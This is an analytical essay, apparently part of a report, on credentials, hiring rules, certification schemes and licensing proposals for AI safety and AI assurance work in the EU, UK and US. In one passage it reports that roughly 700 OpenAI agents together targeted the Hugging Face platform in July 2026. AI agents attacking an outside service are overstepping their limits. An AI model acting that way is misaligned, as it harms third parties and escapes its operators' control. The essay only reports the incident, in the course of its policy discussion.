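MATS has also checked some of its tests against later performance, which few licensing bodies do. Its *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that in an earlier cohort, a randomly chosen accepted applicant had a higher score on a coding test than a randomly chosen rejected one about 77% of the time. But among those accepted, the scores had almost no relation to their mentors' ratings of them.

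The coding test may still be useful, because MATS had ratings only for people it accepted. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* also had complete data on only 55 to 67 fellows in each cohort, too few to rule out a modest correlation. It concludes that MATS can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the top fifth is "largely guesswork." MATS had one place for every 18 applicants, so it probably turned away some who were as good as those it accepted.

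In 2025 MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them, and 123 replied. Better skills was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, but a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21) together got 75. MATS seems to help alumni through credentials and introductions at least as much as through teaching. The answers are the alumni's own opinions, and those with good jobs were probably more likely to reply.

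### Open to whom?

The field isn't closed to people without advanced degrees. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey, found that 40% of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% had a master's and 20% had a PhD. Some of those with bachelor's degrees may have been partway through a PhD. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which anyone can write.

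It is harder to say whether the field is closed to people without an elite education, because those figures give the level of people's degrees but not where they studied or what their parents earned. A field could hire mostly people with bachelor's degrees and still take nearly all of them from ten universities.

The evidence about networks is stronger. In the same survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS. Few entry-level jobs are advertised, and 80,000 Hours advises beginners to gain experience elsewhere before applying for most of the jobs it lists. Helpful advice is also hard to find. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* criticizes how often people who train and recruit newcomers share what they know in chance meetings at effective altruism conferences without writing it down.

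Some experienced people also seem to be rejected for their manner. One commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports hearing from several people trying to switch into the field that others had found them "too rigid and rule-bound". Another blames employers who assign hiring to staff with no expertise in it. These are anecdotes, but they fit Redbird's finding that employers without a formal standard fall back on informal ones.

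On this evidence, people can enter AI safety without an advanced degree, though it is harder without contacts. Anyone can read the papers, run an experiment and post the results, but getting paid to do so usually depends on a small number of people, many of whom know each other. The shortage of places explains some of the difficulty, since even a fair process would have rejected about 2,080 of the 2,200 MATS applicants. The new central review may help applicants without contacts reach the final round, but mentors still rank the candidates and may already know some of them.

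## Official documents: the qualifications governments and universities ask for

MATS can rewrite its selection criteria every year. Governments have less freedom to do so because they usually have to publish their criteria, and rejected applicants can often complain. Some government rules require a degree, some accept a degree or equivalent experience, and some require only demonstrated skill. Rules that accept equivalent experience are the hardest to interpret because so much depends on who decides what is equivalent.

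### Evaluators under the European code

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could do harm on a very large scale. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company can show that it is meeting these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), promise that their evaluation teams will combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant risk.

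The chapter lists "indicative qualifications" for this. One is "a PhD, peer-reviewed and recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience". Another is having designed a published test that is peer-reviewed or widely used. A third is three years of work in a relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is too new for that. A self-taught programmer could therefore qualify through publications, a widely used test or work experience. The requirement to combine skills applies to the team as a whole, so the programmer needn't know any biology if a colleague does.

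The developer is the first to judge whether someone's experience is equivalent. The AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces these rules, can ask for details of the evaluations afterward. But an official may struggle to tell from a report whether the evaluation team was competent.

Developers must normally bring in outside evaluators too. These evaluators need "significant domain expertise", experience in testing models, and procedures for keeping information secure, but the code doesn't mention degrees. They also can't depend on the developer financially, so a firm that earned most of its income from one AI company would presumably not qualify to evaluate that company's models.

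A developer can go without outside evaluators if it looks for qualified ones and fails to appoint any. The code gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. In most occupations, a strict entry rule leaves the work to fewer people, but here it could leave nobody outside the company to do it. A developer that didn't want outsiders would therefore have a reason to set strict qualifications.

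Firmer rules for outside evaluators may be coming. In June 2026 the European Commission's AI Office issued a *Call for participants* (2026) inviting experts to an online workshop on these evaluators' independence and qualifications. The Office chose participants for their experience of evaluating models or their record of "AI governance thought leadership", and didn't ask about degrees. Applicants who had worked on the topic and already belonged to its network of evaluators only had to mention their membership.

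This is a sensible way to find people who know the work, but it also lets established evaluators help set the requirements their future competitors must meet. Collins's complaint about educated people writing job requirements could also apply to experienced evaluators, since newcomers need a developer's permission to gain experience testing unreleased models.

### How a PhD entered the panel's criteria

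The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 people and sets out how to choose them. Members need up-to-date expertise, independence from AI companies, impartiality and the ability to work diligently. The regulation doesn't mention a degree, but it leaves the detailed criteria to a public call for applicants.

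The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required "A PhD in a relevant area OR equivalent experience", along with professional experience and "proven scientific impact". The press release, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), listed the PhD but not the scientific impact.

The call doesn't define "equivalent", so the Commission, which picks the members, decides what counts. Applicants sent a CV and up to two pages about what they could contribute, and could attach a statement from a public authority in a European country vouching for their expertise. The statement might help a strong applicant without a doctorate, but only if someone in government already thinks highly of them.

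Nationality may have excluded more people than education did. At least four-fifths of the panel's members had to come from the EU or three associated countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and no country in this group could have more than three members. That left at most 12 places for experts from elsewhere, including Americans. The European Commission announced its choices in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 people, 11 of them from outside the group, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, an American.

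A place on the panel can lead to work testing AI models. The AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to appoint panel members directly, whereas other experts must go through a call or a procurement procedure. Panel membership, which required a "PhD or equivalent", is therefore becoming a credential itself.

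### Staff jobs at the AI Office

In July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office began looking for about 40 contract staff for 2027, if the budget allows. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists one-year contracts that can be extended to six years in total. Its "technology specialist" profile covers AI safety work such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), interpretability and alignment. The profile describes skills but doesn't name a degree.

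The degree requirement for technology specialists comes from their pay grade, function group IV, the highest for EU contract staff. The *Call for Expression of Interest for Contract Staff* (2026), from the EU's personnel selection office (EPSO), requires at least three years of completed university study, with a diploma, for that grade. It also accepts, "where justified in the interest of the service, professional training of an equivalent level".

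For group IV, the exception covers only professional training, while for the two grades below it covers "professional training or professional experience". A strict official could conclude that a long course counts for group IV and four years of testing models does not. The hiring department decides, so a generous official might well accept the experience. But some people will never learn how an official would decide, because the careers page *What kind of educational qualifications do I need?* gives the three-year minimum without the exception. The page refers readers to the full notice, though an applicant without a degree may have stopped reading by then.

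The same call is far more specific about lawyers. A legal officer needs a master's degree in law and two years' relevant experience, or a bachelor's in law and three years. The AI Office can ask for this because law schools teach roughly what the job needs. AI safety has no standard degree, so technology specialists only need a degree in any subject. A history graduate who learned to test models at home meets this requirement, but a better tester who never went to university may not.

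Some other EU recruitment is even stricter about degrees. A 2026 open competition published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires a three-year degree but no professional experience.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute goes furthest in judging people by their skills. For its *Control Red Team* vacancy, which closed in September 2026, a degree or a published paper is welcome, "but neither is required". Its undated *Research Scientist* advertisement is more demanding, since applicants need "evidence of research excellence". But technical reports count as well as peer-reviewed papers, so researchers who publish outside journals can still apply.

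The institute also supplements civil service pay. At one level in the research scientist advertisement, a "technical talent allowance" roughly doubles the base salary of £55,805, bringing the total to between £105,000 and £115,000. A government can evidently keep its grades and still pay specialists much more, without using a doctorate to justify it.

Security vetting may be a bigger obstacle than education. Not every job requires it, but the AI Security Institute warns that the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A foreign researcher with an excellent record could therefore be rejected just for not having lived in Britain long enough.

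In the United States, the qualifications for a federal job depend on its title. The Office of Personnel Management sorts federal jobs into series and sets minimum qualifications for each. By law, it can require a degree only for scientific, technical or professional work that people couldn't do without that education. Under its 2025 standards, a computer scientist needed a bachelor's degree that included at least 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computing. A data scientist needed a relevant degree, or a similar amount of coursework plus further education or experience. An information technology specialist could qualify on experience alone.

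Testing an AI model could plausibly fall under any of these titles. The title a personnel office chooses might matter more than the work for a self-taught applicant to CAISI, the American testing center.

The Chance to Compete Act, which became law in December 2024, pushes agencies to use skills tests or have experts in the work review applications, instead of relying on questionnaires in which applicants rate themselves. A hiring plan from May 2025 also told agencies to drop unnecessary degree requirements. These changes should help a self-taught applicant for an information technology job. They do much less for the same person applying as a computer scientist, because an applicant who doesn't meet the minimum standard is rejected before anyone tests their skills. CAISI's guest researcher arrangements may offer a way in, though a guest doesn't have the security of a federal job.

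### Universities

Universities rarely have to decide whether AI safety research needs a doctorate, because their job structure already requires one. A postdoctoral researcher has by definition finished a PhD, and most doctoral programs require a bachelor's or master's degree first. Research institutes can be a little more flexible. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a research post with interpretability among its possible specialties. The advertisement asked for "A PhD (or equivalent commensurate professional experience and/or qualifications)". A self-taught researcher could apply, but would probably have to persuade a committee of people with PhDs that their experience was equivalent. As universities open more AI safety centers, they will apply these rules there too, whether or not the work requires such qualifications.

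| Role | Type of rule | Who judges the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a developer's evaluation team under the EU code | Degree or equivalent experience | The developer |
| Outside evaluator under the EU code | Demonstrated skill | The developer |
| Member of the EU scientific panel | Degree or equivalent experience | The Commission |
| Technology specialist at the AI Office | Degree, with a narrow exception for training | The department that is hiring |
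| Red-team researcher at the AI Security Institute | Demonstrated skill | The institute |
| US federal computer scientist (2025 standard) | Degree required | The agency, under a national standard |
| Researcher at the Alan Turing Institute | Degree or equivalent experience | The institute |

### Why officials like diplomas

Requiring a diploma makes hiring decisions easier to defend. People who apply for EU contract jobs can make an administrative complaint, go to court or write to the European Ombudsman. An official who rejected an applicant for lacking a required diploma can justify the decision in one sentence. If the official rejected the applicant because their research was weaker than it looked, a judge might have to hear from experts who disagree.

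Under the July 2026 regulation, a developer may also challenge the independent experts whom the Commission appoints to test its model. The Commission can dismiss an expert if the developer's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria, which include expertise as well as independence. This high standard of proof should protect unconventional experts. But because the Commission can fine developers, their lawyers have good reason to look for grounds for a challenge, and a cautious official may still prefer to appoint a professor.

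The independence criterion also disadvantages experienced model testers. The Commission must consider whether an expert had a contract with any AI company in at least the previous 12 months, and many of the people who have tested the most models did so under such contracts.

Formal rules can also be defended as fair because they make it harder for a manager to hire a friend, which is a concern in a field where so many people know one another. When officials have to judge "equivalent experience" in a subject they don't understand, they will probably ask somebody in the field, which again favors applicants with contacts.

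An official who accepts an applicant's training as equivalent to a degree also agrees to pay that person as a graduate, because the EU's grades link salary to education. Other departments may then want the same exception for their own applicants.

None of these reasons depends on the credential being a degree. EU contract staff already take multiple-choice reasoning tests, with 20 verbal questions in 35 minutes and another 20 on numbers and abstract patterns in 30 minutes. An exam on finding mistakes in model evaluations would be about as easy to defend in court. It would also be more relevant, because job knowledge tests predict performance much better than years of education do. But writing the exam and keeping it up to date would be a lot of work for 40 jobs.

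The number of capable people these rules exclude depends on the level of degree required. Among the MATS alumni surveyed in 2024, requiring a three-year degree would have excluded almost nobody, while strictly requiring a PhD would have excluded about 80%. The survey probably understates the harm from requiring a bachelor's, because people without any degree may have failed to get into MATS. Even so, accepting an "or equivalent" matters much more when the requirement is a PhD than when it is a bachelor's degree.

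### One candidate, three rules

Suppose Inês, a 29-year-old Portuguese programmer, left university after a year. She has lived in London for four years and works for a nonprofit evaluator. She has published two peer-reviewed papers on whether AI models can break into computers, and several companies use a test she wrote.

She can apply for the red-team job at the AI Security Institute, and her lack of a degree shouldn't count against her. Her four years in London should also be enough for most security vetting.

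Her chances of joining the EU's scientific panel are harder to judge. The papers and the test are good evidence of scientific impact, but she has no PhD, and the Commission could reasonably decide that two papers don't make up for that. She would be competing for one of Portugal's three possible places, and she couldn't work for an AI company during her term.

The technology specialist job at the AI Office matches her skills best, but it requires a three-year diploma, which she doesn't have. The exception is for professional training, and she taught herself, so the department would have to interpret it loosely to hire her. She couldn't take a lower-grade job there, because the only one in the call is for paralegals, who also need a diploma. A developer could still put her on its own evaluation team under the EU code, which accepts publications as a qualification. AI Office staff would then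 check the tests she runs, even though she might not be eligible for a job there.

### Who gets the jobs

Job advertisements don't show who was hired. The AI Security Institute could welcome applicants without degrees and still hire mostly people with PhDs, perhaps because those applicants have published more or because interviewers favor people with backgrounds like their own. The AI Office could apply its exception to every good applicant or to none.

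The scientific panel is a partial exception, because the Commission publishes its members' biographies. Most members work in academia, though the panel also includes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. A reader could count the members without a PhD from the biographies. If there were very few, it still wouldn't be clear whether the Commission had rejected such people or they had seen "PhD" in the press release and never applied. The Commission could settle this only by publishing how many people with and without doctorates applied, and how many of each it chose.

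## Schemes and proposals to certify, register or license practitioners

A company that buys an AI audit often can't test the auditors the way a government institute can test the people it hires, because the company may know little about AI and never meet the auditors. In September 2025 the British government published a plan to give such buyers a basis for judging auditors.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies and about 12,500 workers in Britain's AI assurance market. The workforce is more than ten times the number of people in the 2025 count of AI safety organizations. Most of these workers presumably check ordinary business systems, such as hiring software, so a British assurance credential would cover only part of AI safety, mainly outside auditors and some evaluators.

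The government's motive was partly commercial. It valued the market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if more businesses adopted AI. A credential could help the market grow just by reassuring buyers, even if the audits were no better, so growth won't be good evidence that the plan improved quality.

Buyers do have trouble judging quality. The government found it difficult to assess existing certificates, and none came from an organization accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks whether certifiers and testing laboratories are competent. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

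### People, processes or firms

The government considered three ways to raise quality.

| Option | What an assessor checks | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | One person's skills, knowledge and conduct | Firms can show that they employ competent staff | It depends on courses and job boundaries that don't exist yet |
| Certify processes | One procedure, such as a bias audit | Clients get the same procedure from different firms | It is slow and costly, and methods are still changing |
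| Accredit firms | Whether a firm is competent and impartial | Clients can look for a mark they may already trust | There are few standards to judge firms against |

Under the process option, a firm could get a certificate for the way it tests a model's performance. But firms often combine procedures differently for each client, and a certificate might lead people to think that experts agree on a method when they don't. The government also pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms had opted out because of the cost.

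UKAS was already piloting accreditation for organizations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard leaves a lot of room for interpretation. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) quotes an auditor who complained that a company could meet some of the standard's requirements with hardly any work or with an enormous amount.

The government preferred to start with people, mainly because it thought the market wasn't mature enough for the other two options. That reason is only partly convincing, because anyone who writes an exam for auditors also has to know what a good audit is. But examiners can test statistics, or ask whether an auditor may own shares in a client, without agreeing on one correct way to audit a model.

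The UK government thought it "may be premature" to set up a regulated professional body and standard immediately. Nobody had settled which skills the job needed, or where it ended and data science, cybersecurity and privacy work began. Research with the Alan Turing Institute had found that firms mostly trained AI auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. The government therefore wanted a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework first. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with AI auditors. The UK Cyber Security Council's register offered a model.

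### The consortium

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to do this work, initially for one year. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads the consortium. Formerly called the British Computer Society, BCS is a membership body that awards chartered titles to people in computing.

The other founding members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory (which specializes in measurement), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, are also members. Both are fellows of BCS, as is the chair, Emma McGuigan. BCS's chief executive is the vice-chair. The trade association techUK leads an industry advisory group. None of the core members is an AI developer or a specialist evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research.

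| Workstream | Output due in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of what practitioners should know and be able to do |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code and a process for registering people |
| Information access | Requirements for what clients should show those who assess their systems |
| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on standards and on making the British framework work abroad |
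| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth and on the route to a recognized profession |

The roadmap had left registration until the code and the skills framework were ready, but BCS now lists a registration process as a first-year output and calls a professional register a "likely mechanism" for showing that people follow the code. A register of conduct could be useful quite early, because removing someone who hid a conflict of interest doesn't require settled science. But clients may assume that registered auditors are also competent, even though nobody would have tested their skills.

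By September 2026 the consortium was working on the code, the skills framework and a map of the information that assurance firms need, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), an announcement for a meeting that month. The sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body. The first certificate will probably be for AI auditing, which techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) calls the most mature part of the market. The consortium may need a new sponsor, because the government broke up the department that had convened it, about six weeks after the launch.

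BCS was campaigning for registration long before it led the consortium. Its *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community* states that everyone in a high-stakes technology role, "in particular AI", should be a registered professional. BCS also reported that its recommendations "feature throughout" the roadmap. BCS may well be right about registration, but it would gain members and influence if the profession were built around a register.

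Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, compared AI assurance with medicine, law and engineering at a conference in Edinburgh. She cited a survey in which four out of five BCS members wanted recognized ethics training or certification, according to *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* (O'Sullivan, 2026). This is weak evidence of demand, since American software engineers also supported a licensing exam that hardly any of them took.

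Logan also mentioned the July 2026 incident in which roughly 700 OpenAI agents together targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is a weak argument for certifying outside auditors because the attack began inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's staff and managers were best placed to prevent it, and a voluntary British register wouldn't bind them.

### What assurance workers think

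Groves and colleagues, at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or certification. Nearly all favored some kind of certification or accreditation, but they didn't agree on who should run it, and many suggested their own organization.

The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance requires technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience managing risk. They thought it unlikely that one person would know all three subjects in depth, so they preferred teams of specialists. This complicates certifying individuals, because a good team might include a statistician who knows little law and a lawyer who can't program, and both could fail an exam that covered all three subjects.

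Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialties, which would solve that problem but leave each track with few candidates. A British track in testing models for biological risks might attract too few to keep its exam going, as happened with the American software exam.

Experienced people may also have little use for a certificate. One interviewee said that many people already doing the work have a lot of expertise and "don't need another certification." Groves and colleagues warn that the certificate could then become a sign of inexperience. In Spence's terms, able people could signal their ability more easily with something like a list of past clients, and only newcomers would take the exam. A scheme could avoid this by admitting experienced people on the basis of their past work, but they would then get the title without passing the exam that their future competitors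 had to take.

It would also be hard to decide how specific the exam should be. A certificate in testing today's models may soon be out of date, but a bank may learn very little from a certificate in general principles about whether its auditor understands banking rules. Groves and colleagues worry that some holders of a general certificate would take it as proof that they could approve systems in a specialized field.

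Fifteen interviews can't show how common these views are. Several interviewees had a stake in certification, so their support for it is weaker evidence than their doubts.

### The certificates already on sale

Other organizations have begun certifying practitioners without waiting for the consortium. IAPP, an international association that began with privacy professionals, has offered its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate since April 2024. AI governance here means the rules, roles and checks an organization uses to manage its AI systems. IAPP says the certificate has no prerequisites, so a self-taught programmer can take the exam.

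The exam costs $799, or $649 for members, and lasts two and three-quarter hours plus a break, according to IAPP's *AIGP Exam*. It has 100 questions, 85 of which count toward the score. Holders have to renew every two years by earning 20 credits of continuing education, and nonmembers also pay a $250 fee.

All the questions on IAPP's AIGP exam are multiple choice. One sample question in the *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) is about the main purpose of an AI impact assessment. The right answer is to understand the system's possible benefits and harms, and the wrong ones include its return on investment and computing needs. The exam also has case studies, which are probably harder. But the syllabus covers laws, standards and management, so a person could pass without having tested a model. That may be fine for someone who writes a company's AI policy, but not for someone who evaluates models.

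IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study for its exam. Suppose a strong candidate needs 30 hours and a weak one needs 120, and both value their time at $50 an hour. Including the exam fee, the certificate would cost the strong candidate about $2,300 and the weak one about $6,800. If it raised their earnings by $5,000 in total, only the strong candidate would want it. If it raised their earnings by $5,000 every year, both would want it, and it would distinguish between them only if the weak candidate kept failing the exam.

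The exam has some evidence of content validity. IAPP surveys qualified professionals and turns their answers into a list of topics, and an exam board uses statistical analysis to set the pass mark. The survey is a reasonable way to find out what people in these jobs do, but neither step is evidence that exam scores predict job performance.

The AIGP also lacks the accreditation that some of IAPP's other certificates have. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body, accredits four of IAPP's privacy certificates under an international standard for certifying people. IAPP (2025) acknowledges this gap but says it follows the same procedures for the AIGP. In September 2026, it still listed only the privacy certificates as accredited. Accreditation would give buyers an outside check on how IAPP writes and runs the exam, but not on whether the exam predicts good work.

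ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, offers the Advanced in AI Audit certificate (AAIA). The AAIA concentrates on audit, whereas the AIGP covers governance as a whole, according to the training company Tech Jack Solutions. ISACA restricts the AAIA to people who already hold an audit or accountancy qualification, such as its own certificate for information systems auditors. This restriction makes the AAIA more plausible as evidence of audit experience, but excludes skilled evaluators who have never been auditors.

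The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers a Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate, which it developed with Northeastern University. Nobody controls the title "AI safety expert", so anyone can offer such a certificate. BABL AI, ForHumanity and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors train or certify people to audit AI systems.

No government makes any of these certificates a general condition of working in AI assurance. The certificates may also be missing from the lists of approved qualifications that governments do keep. For example, Training Camp, which sells exam preparation, notes that neither the AIGP nor ISACA's AI certificates count toward the requirements for cybersecurity posts in the US defense department.

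In an essay written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, IAPP recalled that demand for privacy professionals grew exponentially once regulators required organizations to appoint qualified people. It wanted lawmakers to recognize AI governance in the same way and predicted that the world would soon need "hundreds of thousands" of such professionals. The comparison with privacy is a fair way to forecast how a profession grows, but the number of jobs doesn't show whether having more certified staff made people's data safer.

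In September 2026 IAPP also published a description of the whole workforce. Casovan explains in *AI Governance Skills Framework* that the description is based on IAPP's surveys from 2023 to 2026 and job advertisements from January to July 2026. It divides the work into policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance.

IAPP's framework makes assurance one of eight branches of AI governance, while the British consortium is trying to make it a separate profession. In Abbott's terms, the two groups are offering different settlements. If employers adopt IAPP's framework, auditors may become specialists within a profession that IAPP trains and certifies. If they adopt the consortium's, BCS or another British body is more likely to keep the register. Employers could use both, but auditors might then have to pay for two credentials.

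### The accountants' shortcut

Accountants have a claim to AI assurance work that doesn't depend on creating a new profession. In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), published by ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, its head of technology policy, Esther Mallowah, argues that existing standards such as ISAE 3000 can be applied to AI assurance, though people can debate whether they are sufficient.

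ISAE 3000 is an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Practitioners must be independent and competent, agree with the client on criteria, collect evidence and write a conclusion. They can use it to assess, for example, a company's carbon emissions or security controls.

The standard could be very useful for AI audits because it covers problems that AI specialists might neglect, such as what to do when a client withholds evidence. But it doesn't contain criteria for judging an AI system. An accountant could follow it carefully and confirm that a developer had run all the tests in its safety policy, even if the tests were too easy. Someone else would have to do the harder work of deciding which tests to run on a dangerous model.

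The standard lets practitioners use other experts, so accountants would probably sign the report while evaluators did the testing. Evaluators would then be subordinate to accountants, much as English managing clerks were to solicitors. Evaluators might accept this if accountancy firms paid them well and reported their findings unchanged. But the accountant signing the report might not understand the technical argument well enough to notice if a manager had softened it.

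Accountants are also helping to shape the AI assurance market. *AI Assurance Forum explores practical approaches to third-party AI assurance* (Ralton) describes an event at Imperial College London that ICAEW helped organize to apply lessons from London's older assurance professions to AI. ICAEW reported that a speaker at another of its events said of AI assurance that "there's no university course for this". Until such a course exists, an established profession with its own training, ethics code and disciplinary system has an advantage.

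### A license to build AI

All of these certificates are voluntary. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes requiring AI engineers to have a license to build commercial AI products. Sharma blames many of AI's harms on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to.

Under Sharma's proposal, engineers would police one another and develop technical standards for particular uses of AI that are independent of any one company's commercial interests. Engineers at competing companies would also have a reason to share what they learned about safety. An engineer could refuse an unsafe order on the ground that obeying would break professional rules.

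Shared knowledge is a benefit, but it doesn't require a license. Researchers can share methods at conferences if their employers let them, and a license wouldn't necessarily override a confidentiality agreement. Independence is also hard to achieve, because the people who know most about building advanced models mostly work for the companies that build them, and they would probably fill the committees that wrote the standards.

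Legislators would also have to decide who counts as an AI engineer. Some people write training code, while others choose the data, adapt a finished model or connect it to a company's database. Knight and Leveson found a similar boundary hard to draw for software in 2002, and it is harder to draw for AI because models now do some of the engineering. Under a law that covered all of these people, a small business might need a licensed engineer to set up a chatbot, but one limited to people who train the largest models would miss someone who downloaded such a model and removed its safeguards.

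A narrower law could license only the person who approves a high-risk system, as states do with engineering plans. That would solve much of the definition problem, but it would leave most AI engineers without a license, and so without the protection Sharma wants to give them.

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that the institutions that employ developers will always constrain them, and that blaming AI's harms on unethical individuals draws attention away from harmful business models. For example, an engineer might build a system that keeps teenagers online late at night because the company profits from it. A board could revoke the engineer's license, but the company would still have the same reason to build the system.

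In the same article, Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with systems such as police facial recognition, but objects to relying on professional ethics without addressing the company's own conduct. Sharma's answer is that licensed engineers could resist the company from inside, though whether they could depends on what happens to employees who try.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

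On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

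The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still pass on something the company is entitled to keep secret. An outsider can't tell whether this happened without seeing the messages and the policies.

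The case helps show what a license would protect, though it doesn't directly test Sharma's argument, because the dispute was about communication rather than refusing an order to build something. A license alone wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from firing anyone. Unlike a client who needs an engineer's seal, OpenAI didn't need a signature from any of these three researchers to release a model. Even if it had, it could have looked for another licensed researcher to sign.

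A professional code might have helped them more. If it had required researchers to answer an evaluator's questions honestly, Korbak could have pointed to a duty that existed before the dispute. A disciplinary board could also have reviewed the evidence and issued a finding that future employers might trust more than either side's account. But the board would need members who didn't work for OpenAI or its competitors, and the power to obtain OpenAI's records.

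A license could also have made things worse for the researchers. Professional codes usually include a duty of confidentiality, so OpenAI could have complained to the board that they had broken it. An employee who loses a license may have to leave the occupation instead of finding another job in it, and that threat could make employees more cautious about talking to outsiders.

A law against retaliation would deal with the problem more directly. It could protect anyone, licensed or not, who gave relevant safety information to a regulator or an approved evaluator. That would include a security guard or a data analyst who noticed something wrong. The law could also set rules for trade secrets and dangerous technical details. Lawmakers wouldn't have to wait for AI safety to become a profession before passing it, and they could still add a professional code.

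### Regulating the company or the model

Governments can also regulate companies and their products. New York City's Local Law 144, for instance, requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75.

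Groves and colleagues' interviewees saw a serious gap in this measure because it ignores accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would tend to have a ratio close to 1, which looks fair, but it would be useless for finding good employees. Better-qualified auditors wouldn't fix this if the law still required the same measure. Some interviewees still valued the law because it made audits normal, and one wanted annual AI audits to be compulsory so that companies would expect a check every year.

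The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes developers responsible for ensuring that their evaluators are qualified. This suits teamwork better than licensing individuals does, but developers are the first to judge their own evaluators.

SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have had the state's attorney general certify private organizations to assess developers' AI systems. This would have let the state use expertise that its own officials lack, but the state would have needed to stop developers from choosing the most lenient assessor.

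An industry standards body, an idea under discussion in September 2026, would leave even more of the work to the companies. They know their systems best and could update a standard faster than a legislature. But they would also be subject to the standards they set. Leland expected a profession to set its minimum standard too high, since that keeps competitors out. AI companies might set theirs too low to save money and time, or large companies might favor paperwork that a start-up couldn't afford. Outside members with voting power, published reasons for each decision and a regulator able to overrule the body would reduce both risks.

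Rules for companies seem a better starting point than a license for every AI engineer. A government can identify the few companies that train the most capable models without defining an entire occupation. It would still need competent people to check the companies' work. Licensing the person who signs the final report would have some force if the developer couldn't release the model without the signature and couldn't choose or dismiss the signer.
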